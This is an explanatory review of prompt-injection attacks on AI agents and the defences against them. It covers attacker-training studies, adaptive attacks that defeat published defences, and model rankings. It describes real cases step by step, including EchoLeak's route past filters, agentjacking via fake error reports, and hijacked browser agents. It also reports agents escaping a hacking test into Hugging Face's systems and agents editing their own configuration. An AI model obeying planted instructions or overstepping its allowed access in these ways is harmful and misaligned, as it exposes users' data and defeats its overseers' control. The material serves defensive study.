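People can't write enough attacks by hand, so developers train a second model to produce them. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm tested whether defenders learn more from an attack model that is better at breaking in. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. They retrained each model on each tool's successful attacks, using both retraining methods, then tested the retrained models against three attacks that were not in the training data. The table shows how many of 40 AgentDojo test cases the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

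| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith had found more attacks than RL-Hammer against both models, 7,132 to 4,282 on Qwen and 1,783 to 1,671 on Llama, so the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But only one of the gaps is wider than two test cases, and if each setup were a coin toss, the larger set would do worse in at least three of the four 31% of the time. The two Llama sets were also nearly the same size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected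 Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots. The study is decent evidence that a larger set of attacks need not produce a stronger defence, but much weaker evidence that a larger set does harm.

He and colleagues think that once one of the attack tools finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it keeps repeating that trick across tasks because doing so earns its reward. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but these mechanisms respond to differences in wording, so a reworded version of the same trick can satisfy them. RL-Hammer's creators reported that the tool satisfied its mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of such rewordings may therefore have memorised only a handful of tricks.

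He and colleagues built PIPETTE to reward variety of method. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies. Each new injection $d$ then gets a score, $ES(d)$, from 0 to 1, for how well the existing dictionary explains it. The attack tool earns an extra reward of

$$r_{cov} = \Phi_{adv}(\tau')\,(1 - ES(d))$$

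so a familiar trick earns almost nothing extra, and neither does novel gibberish that fails to hijack the agent. In training the defender, PIPETTE also gives feedback on individual tokens, since a single score for a whole run can't tell a model which step went wrong.

Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf injections then worked in less than half a percent of AgentDojo attempts on average for each of the two small models. Attackers that could revise an injection around 250 times succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. These attackers also ran on a small model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that more injections might succeed with a larger budget.

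Training a model to resist planted instructions can make it much less useful. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B completed about 16% of the clean AgentDojo tasks, down from 40%. Some of its apparent resistance in the table may be incompetence, because an agent that rarely completes any task will rarely complete the attacker's. PIPETTE avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 60 of the 97 clean tasks before training and 63 after.

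OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against other models or versions of itself. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before wider deployment, partly because, the company says, its latest models already scored near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests.

### Filters and internal steering

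Instead of changing the model, a developer can add a classifier, a separate model that checks retrieved content and blocks anything resembling an injection. This is easy to add, but when the classifier blocks an email, the agent also loses the email's useful contents. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, the classifier PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than training with PIPETTE did, but the agent using PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

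Russinovich's defence, CounterSteer, alters the model's internal activity. He uses pairs of cases that differ in whether the model follows an embedded instruction to estimate a direction in that activity that corresponds to treating text as an instruction. CounterSteer then subtracts this direction from the activity at every token of tool output. It makes the same change to harmless and malicious text, so it has no detector for an attacker to fool.

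CounterSteer reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on five open-weights models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93–100% of their benign utility, though they lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the retrieved text. On the capable models, the rival defences that allowed fewer hijackings than CounterSteer either lost 22–89% of benign utility or required retraining. CounterSteer needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't install it.

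### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can overstate its strength, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks revised to beat each one. The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that propose an injection, observe the result and try a better one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

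AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but the revised attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Two other defences work through the prompt, one by marking off parts of the text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Attack success against these rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four classifiers, three let through more than 90% of the revised attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously hostile and presented the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

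These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked classifiers, their search received the classifier's confidence score after each try. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds to it, but can often buy access to the same product and practise in private. The 90% figures show that a determined attacker could break these defences, but they are weak evidence of how often a typical user would be attacked.

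In early 2025, the US standards agency NIST reported that newly developed attacks hijacked an AgentDojo agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. This gap between new and existing attacks has persisted. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent with a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

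Cisco found something similar in conversations where the attacker is the user. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time in conversations where the attacker could rephrase and escalate. For three Amazon models, the success rate was lower in conversations than with single messages.

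Some newer defences have held up better against revised attacks. CounterSteer reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another, and the highest success rate against PIPETTE was 10%. The team that built each defence also ran the attacks on it. Both teams published serious attempts to break their own work, which is more than most of the 12 earlier teams did, but outsiders with bigger budgets have yet to report on either defence.

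### Rates for the leading models

Developers publish some results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat compared the documents of four companies and found that they had little in common. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in browser tests with the company's additional safeguards off. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April, reports a score of 0.963 against known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

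Even if OpenAI's score is read as a 3.7% failure rate, it does not show that GPT-5.5 was eight or nine times safer than Opus 4.8, because the tests differed. OpenAI used familiar attacks, while Anthropic's attacker could adapt, and the models were doing different work. If anything, Anthropic's test, which produced the higher failure rate, was the more informative one.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched an independent public tracker that makes models easier to compare by running them through the same benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, while the rate for Nvidia's open-weights Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's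 *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither article mentions whether developers' separate filters were running. Gray Swan develops some of its benchmarks with Nvidia, but favouritism is not an obvious concern because Nvidia's model came last.

In a contest run by Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). To succeed, they had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and they did so at least once with every model. The paper on the results (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which make some of the leading models.

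That result is weaker than it sounds, because the contest averaged about 21,000 attacks per model, and even a model that followed a planted instruction only once in 10,000 attempts would probably have been hijacked at least once. The differences between models are more informative. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and was not consistently related to how capable they were.

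*Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that an earlier contest, in spring 2025, drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000, or a little over 3%, succeeded. The Decoder gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks, which plant text in content the agent retrieves, and 5.7% for direct attacks, which the user types. Both rates are higher than the overall rate, so the three can't all be shares of the same attempts, and the researchers must have counted the two types some other way. The comparison still suggests that indirect attacks worked much better.

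### What repeated attempts do

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if attackers can easily make many attempts. The formula for repeated readings of a stored injection also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 works is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is more than 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attacks can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. Some tasks are safer than others. If one of 100 agents always obeys a certain injection and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each agent the attacker still controls only one. If the chance of success $p$ varies from case to case, the expected share of cases broken after $n$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p)^n$. For more than one attempt,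 this is always lower than the result of using the average $p$ in the formula.

In PIPETTE, one of the adaptive attackers had 248 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, that many would break about 71% of cases. The adaptive attackers broke at most 10%, even though the researchers had picked cases where an unprotected model was weak. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.5% figure comes from different attacks on a broader set of tasks, but most of the remaining cases were evidently hard to break by trying again.

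An attacker can learn from each failure what to change, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. The attacker can also make these attempts away from the target. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share of attacks that carry over from one model to another at 15% to 50%. CAISI found that attacks that worked on more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An agent's owner might therefore see only one suspicious email after the attacker has tested many earlier versions elsewhere.

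Agents that run on the same model also tend to fail together. Suppose 100 companies use one model and injections succeed 1% of the time on average. An attacker who sends the same text to all of them may fail everywhere for months and then find a version that hijacks a large share of them at once, rather than hijacking one company with each attempt. An average over many different injections doesn't show this risk.

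### Whether the problem is soluble

OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. One reason to think so is that models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. Defences that act on the model change how likely it is to obey planted instructions, but none can guarantee that data won't be treated as instructions, as a parameterised query does for a database. Ye and colleagues expect an endless cycle of new attacks and fixes as long as defences rely on memorising attacks. An attacker can also use anything that can be written in ordinary language, so the supply of new attacks is practically unlimited.

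Measured success rates, however, have fallen a long way. NIST's new attacks succeeded 81% of the time in early 2025, while attacks on the best models in Gray Swan's tracker succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Those were different tests with different attackers, so the two figures can't establish a trend toward zero. Comparing models within the tracker is more informative because they faced the same test. Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL both take in instructions and data as one stream of tokens, but the success rate was 2.3% against Gemini and 94.3% against Nemotron. The shared stream makes injection possible, but how often it works depends heavily on what the developer does.

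Generating new attacks during training, instead of collecting a set beforehand, is a plausible route to further progress. Nasr and colleagues note that this made image classifiers meaningfully more robust. The classifiers resisted only the kinds of attack used in training, though, which is a serious limitation when attacks are written in English. A model that tracked the true source of a passage, whatever its style, would do better. Researchers could use Ye and colleagues' probes to check whether a new model has learned to do this or has only memorised more attacks.

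Prompt injection probably can't be ruled out completely, but it may well be possible to make attacks rare and difficult. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent does. A 2% failure rate is tolerable in an agent that collects recipes, but much less so in one that can pay invoices, because an attacker will keep looking for the cases that fall within the 2%. Banks face a similar problem because people fall for fraud too, so a sensible bank trains its staff to spot it and also limits how much one deceived clerk can transfer.

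## What a hijacked agent can do with its permissions

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. In the textbook example, a compiler, which turns source code into working software, had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

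A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, but its authority is much broader than that of the programs the term first described. When someone connects an assistant to their mailbox, the mail server treats the assistant's requests as that person's own. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can send email without a password, because the server checks only whether the account may send it, not who wrote the text that led the agent to do so. Monitoring can have the same weakness. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems did not flag an agent's malicious actions because they came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

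A hijacked agent can also ask another agent to do something its own safeguards block. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an experiment in which the security company Zenity got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to add a delivery address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to do it, and Rufus completed the order without having to be manipulated itself.

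### The same text in different agents

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's latest invoice to a stranger. A summariser that reads only that page can't access the invoice or send it, so the worst likely result is a bad summary. If it can also read the user's files, it could find the invoice but still couldn't send it. If it can also send email, the attack can succeed. The planted text is the same in each case, and the model may be equally likely to obey it.

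An agent can leak data without a tool designed for sending it. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how Superhuman AI, an email assistant, followed a planted instruction while summarising mail and submitted the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant could display images from Google's document service, and a request for an image there could submit data to a form. Superhuman has since fixed this.

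The user's request doesn't limit the damage either. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test in which Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, was given a summarising task and ended up opening Gmail and sending its contents to an address the testers controlled. Perplexity closed the gaps before launch. *BrokenClaw Part 7* (2026), by the independent researcher veganmosfet, reports that OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, ran an attacker's code after being asked to summarise an email.

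A change in settings can make an existing flaw worse. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another browser extension forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. A forged click isn't prompt injection, but the severity of a prompt injection depends on the agent's permissions in the same way.

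### From permissions to power

Each kind of permission gives whoever controls the agent a different kind of power, and most can lead to others.

| Permission | Power it gives | How that power can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private data | Information | Messages may contain passwords or sign-in links |
| Using credentials | Access | A copied key can work elsewhere after the agent stops |
| Running code | Machines | The machine may hold files, keys and network connections |
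| Paying | Resources | Money buys computing power and services |
| Sending messages | Influence | Recipients trust someone they know |
| Administration | More permissions | The agent can loosen the limits on everything else |

An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a user's email can sometimes get into the user's other accounts too, because some services let people sign in through a link sent to their inbox. Most users probably don't realise that email access carries this risk. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Zenity's researchers found a way to exploit this on Claude.ai with a hijacked browser agent that could read the victim's Gmail. An attacker could extract a code from the sign-in email and use it to enter the victim's Claude.ai account. If the victim had connected Google Drive, Slack or GitHub to Claude.ai, the attacker might reach those too.

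An agent that can run code may be able to give an attacker control of the machine it works on. In a 2025 attack on Manus, a general-purpose agent that works on a cloud computer, planted text made the agent use one of its own tools to open that computer's code editor to the internet. According to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, Manus then shared the address and password with the attacker, who could use the machine directly without any further prompt injection.

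A hijacked agent that can send messages can affect people who never installed an agent. In another Zenity experiment, a researcher asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and text hidden on the sign-up page made it message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. Each message asked the recipient to sign up too. Recipients would probably pay much more attention to this invitation than to the same one from a stranger. OpenAI told the researchers that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year.

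Administration rights may be the most valuable permission because they can be used to obtain the others. GitLab published an advisory about a flaw in AgenticMail, software that connects agents to email. An outsider's message could reach a coding agent that ran under its operator's identity with its permission checks off. The software checked the sender on a less powerful route but not on this one. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a weakness in Google's AI platform through which one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. The attack required only one editing permission, which a project's owner might not consider an administration right.

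### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to make it leak this data. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it later received the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

The attacker sent an employee an email that read like a business request but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot gathered sensitive details from the material available to it and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but the employee's software loaded images automatically, and its request for the image delivered the details to the attacker.

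Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links, and a browser policy that allowed images only from approved domains. Aim Labs got past the classifier by writing as though to a human reader, past the filter by using a link format it didn't remove, and past the policy by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service. Security researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee never had to click anything.

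Copilot gained no new permissions and read only what the employee could already read, but the attacker gained the benefit of that access. Reddy and Gujral call this full privilege escalation, which seems a little misleading. As expected with a confused deputy, a check of Copilot's own permissions would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration by researchers against a real product, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (Matsuoka, 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*).

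### Agentjacking

In June 2026, the company Tenet Security showed that an attack using text planted in error logs works in practice. The attack targeted Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can submit reports, and anyone else can use that key to submit one too.

Muncaster (2026) describes how the attack works in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report containing text that looks like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through a tool server, mistakes the attacker's text for genuine advice and runs the command it contains with the developer's full privileges. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* notes that the attacker needs no malware,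 stolen password or breach of the target.

Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. The researchers carried out this demonstration on working systems, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm, so it is better evidence about deployed agents than a laboratory test would be.

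Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that could be used to submit a false report. Some of them may not connect a coding agent to Sentry, so the number measures exposure only to the first step of the attack. The 85% is hard to interpret because neither Muncaster nor SC Media explains whether it is a share of attempts or of targets. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so its numbers deserve some caution, though the basic finding needs less. It warned that an attacker could use the method to steal cloud credentials and private source code, but its own test code reportedly did far less.

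Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. The filter may block familiar attack wording, but Sentry still has to accept reports from strangers and the agents still have to read them. A fuller fix would probably have to restrict what a coding agent can run.

### The Manus email flaw

Salt Labs, another security company, tested Manus in 2026 while it was connected to a Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the first attempt, an email with a hidden instruction, failed because Manus recognised it as malicious and warned the owner. But the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to act on the email before a safety mechanism interrupted it.

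They then sent a small program in an obscure encoding. Manus apparently tried to decode the text and, in doing so, ran the program on the server where the agent works. Manus warned the owner again, but only after the program had run. This too was a demonstration, and the program was harmless. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

In EchoLeak and agentjacking, Copilot and the coding agents followed text they mistook for a legitimate instruction. Manus may instead have run the attacker's code while reading it, without following any instruction. If so, training the model to disregard commands in emails might not have helped.

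### Penetration tests and OpenClaw's defaults

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests on two proprietary agent products, attacking them with their owners' consent to find as many ways in as they could. They found much the same weaknesses as in hobbyists' projects, even though the commercial products go through security reviews.

One product was an assistant that fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub. Anyone who could view a project could report a bug, and the assistant would work on it once the project's owner tagged the report. The researchers hid instructions in what looked to the owner like an ordinary bug report, but the assistant read the full text. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of these can start other commands, so the researchers could run any command. The assistant's environment was also poorly isolated, and from inside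 it they could reach storage that held copies of other projects. An outsider who could only report bugs could have reached private code this way.

The developers had reasoned that an owner who tags a report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner in this attack never saw the instructions, so it is unclear what they consented to.

The other product let customers build their own agents. When the researchers asked for code that would open a remote connection to the provider's system, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still ran it. The system didn't restrict outgoing connections and kept data from one run to the next. The attacker in this test was a customer, not an outsider planting text, so the test is better evidence of what a hijacked agent could reach than of how easily someone could hijack it. The researchers had access to the first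 product's code and infrastructure plans, which made their work faster, though they think a determined attacker could have worked out similar information.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's design and code as they stood in February 2026. OpenClaw usually runs with the same privileges as the person who installed it, so it can read their files and run their programs. It offers sandboxes, which limit what a program can touch, but its main session runs outside them by default. Users can also list the contacts and tools they approve. The rules apply at several levels and can override one another in complicated ways, so a user could weaken them by accident.

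*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is harsher, describing OpenClaw as running without rigorous isolation. The accounts probably differ because this one mostly describes OpenClaw without the protections that users can turn on, while the earlier account includes them. The paper also reports that OpenClaw often keeps the keys to other services in unencrypted files. A hijacked agent that can read those files can give an attacker access to those services.

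Limits on what an agent may do give little protection if the agent can edit the file that sets them. OpenClaw can change its own program files and configuration, so Eykholt and colleagues think an injection could, in theory, make it switch off its security features. On a computer that lets it act as administrator without a password, it could also change the users' passwords and keep control of the machine. They present this as a consequence of the design, not as something they did. A similar attack has worked on the coding agent Amp, where planted text could trick the agent into updating its own configuration. Willison lists the flaw, fixed by August 2025, in *The Summer of Johann*.

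Later tests showed that attackers could exploit some of OpenClaw's access. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* summarizes research by two teams. Imperva got OpenClaw to run code by planting text in items such as shared contacts, a flaw that has since been patched. Varonis got an agent to forward fake cloud credentials by sending it a single email.

### What access users grant

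The investment firm Menlo surveyed consumers for a 2026 report. According to TechRadar, the survey found that 36% had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage, 27% to calendars, 23% to health apps and 20% to financial accounts. TechRadar doesn't say whether these percentages refer to all consumers or only to those who use agents. Menlo invests in AI companies, so it benefits if agents appear popular.

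One in five is still a lot of people to let an agent into their financial accounts, even though Menlo describes access to sensitive applications as "far less common". People who withhold their bank account but share the mailbox that receives its sign-in or password-reset messages may also have protected the account less than they think.

### What real attackers have tried

Criminals have mostly aimed at theft, fraud or destruction that takes only a few steps. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, Forever Security described an instruction file planted on a real customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*,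 the file directed coding agents to install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user signed in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before meaningful damage occurred.

Matsuoka describes two earlier incidents that reached agents through compromised software. In July 2025, an attacker slipped an instruction to destroy local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, but a syntax error prevented the instruction from running. The next month, malware in packages belonging to Nx, a programming tool, stole credentials from developers' computers. It also tried to make any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agents it found there search for sensitive files, with their permission prompts turned off. The attackers didn't need to plant text on a web page or in an email because their malware was already running on the machine, but they still used the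 agents as confused deputies.

Attackers who want to steal something have reason to keep the attack short. Once they have a password, they can use it themselves, and they have little reason to leave further work to an agent that might refuse, make a mistake or alert its owner. In these cases, any lasting power would go to the attacker rather than the agent.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an outsider hijacked a working agent and the agent then pursued wider access over time. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since victims may not recognise a hijacking and companies don't always disclose one. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no real example of his scenario, in which a signal triggers dormant instructions in many agents and they start destroying data. His finding is much narrower and doesn't rule out an agent that quietly gathers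 access.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes the nearest criminal case, an attack tool that Symantec caught in the summer of 2026 using a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The tool searches for models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them without permission to plan break-ins. It instructs the model to find targets, steal credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking a human. It came with about 74 tools, some for finding more leaked keys and exposed models. Symantec concluded that each compromise was "capable of funding the next", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

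That is an explicit attempt to gain access and resources over a long period. However, the operators wrote the model's entire prompt rather than injecting a goal into an agent working for someone else. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, and Symantec didn't say how many victims the tool had compromised. The case is good evidence of what some criminals want a model to do, but not of what a model accomplished.

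Agents have gained access to real systems beyond those they were given at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Matsuoka, they took about 17,600 actions over five days, collecting cloud credentials and moving through internal networks without a human directing each step. The agents were pursuing the goal of OpenAI's own test, which ran with some safeguards turned off, rather than a goal injected by an outsider.

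## How system design limits what an injection can achieve

Even if developers can't make a model immune to injection, they can assume it will sometimes follow an outsider's instructions and build the surrounding software so that the outsider gains little.

### Two rules for combining permissions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft.

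The inbox assistant has all three with only two tools. Its fetching tool provides both private data and untrusted content, because the user's own correspondence and strangers' emails arrive in the same mailbox. Its sending tool provides outside communication. The owner could remove the sending tool and have the assistant save drafts for the user to send. That may not be enough, because Willison counts anything that can make a web request as outside communication, including loading an image, as in EchoLeak, or showing a link for the user to click.

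Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different sources, and sometimes one connection is enough. Willison describes a GitHub tool server that could read private code, read bug reports that anyone can write, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
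- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these within a session. If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

Meta applies the rule to an inbox assistant much like this one. The assistant could keep B and C if it reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could keep A and C if it has no access to sensitive data, for instance in a test environment. Most people would recognise only the third option, keeping A and B, as an email assistant. It would read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

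Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An assistant that can read the inbox and delete messages, but can't contact anyone, doesn't have the lethal trifecta, but it breaks the Rule of Two because a stranger's email could make it delete the user's mail. Willison's rule is about data theft, while Meta's also covers destruction and unwanted payments.

Both rules are harder to apply than they look. A trusted friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of their account, so a list of approved senders doesn't guarantee trustworthy mail. Long-term memory causes a similar problem. Meta applies its limit to each session and treats a fresh context window as a new start, but an instruction saved to memory in an earlier session can enter one that otherwise contains nothing from outside. An agent with no private data could still send spam, which Meta says its rule doesn't address.

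### CaMeL

The two rules limit what an agent can access. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which lets an agent have all three properties but limits how untrusted text can influence its actions. Suppose a user asks the inbox assistant to send the accountant the amount on Marta's latest invoice.

1. A planning model reads the request and the list of tools, but no email. It writes a short program that finds Marta's latest invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the accountant's address and sends the amount there.
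2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives Marta's email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the amount.
3. The software labels each value with its origin. The amount came from an email, and the address came from the user's contacts. A value made from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a written policy. The policy might let information from the mailbox go only to addresses in the user's contacts.

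If the email also contains an order to forward every invoice to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can't forward anything and the program has no step that does. Like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the structure of the command before any untrusted data arrives, so planted text can't add a step or choose a tool. The guarantee depends on correct software, a sensible policy and accurate tool descriptions, but not on how well either model resists injection.

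CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the content of an allowed action is correct. If Marta's invoice is forged, the accountant receives a false amount. A policy could block every figure that comes from an email, but it would block genuine invoices too. The plan may also include a choice that depends on untrusted text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. Under CaMeL, the page's author could determine which of them gets the email but couldn't add another recipient.

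Two teams have retested CaMeL on AgentDojo, and neither recorded a successful attack. However, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent and was much slower. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack under way, Wen and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 29.97% of the users' tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent. He, Zhu and colleagues found rates of 38.04% and 57.61% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their timing test, CaMeL averaged 165 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the undefended agent.

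The planner fails some tasks because it must plan what to do with an email before the email is read. However, both teams were promoting a rival defence and used fairly small models from before 2026. A stronger model would probably write better plans, so the loss could be smaller today. CaMeL also compares better under attack. Across four kinds of attack on Gemini, it completed 42.52% of the users' tasks, compared with 42.72% for the undefended agent, which also carried out some of the attackers' tasks.

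### Relaxing the plan

Other designs restore some of the agent's freedom. IPIGuard also plans the tool calls in advance, but lets the agent make extra calls if they only read information. In tests by He, Zhu and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 3.43% of cases on average. On Gemini, IPIGuard completed 73.91% of the tasks, well above the undefended agent. Part of this gain was unrelated to security, because the fixed order of calls kept Gemini working where it otherwise often stopped to ask the user for the current time.

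DRIFT lets the agent depart from its plan if a validator approves the new call, and Progent applies a permission policy to each call. In tests by Wen and colleagues using GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 1.29% of the time against DRIFT and 7.17% against Progent, compared with 30.66% without a defence. The agent completed 58.48% of tasks with DRIFT and 63.42% with Progent, which was almost as many as without a defence.

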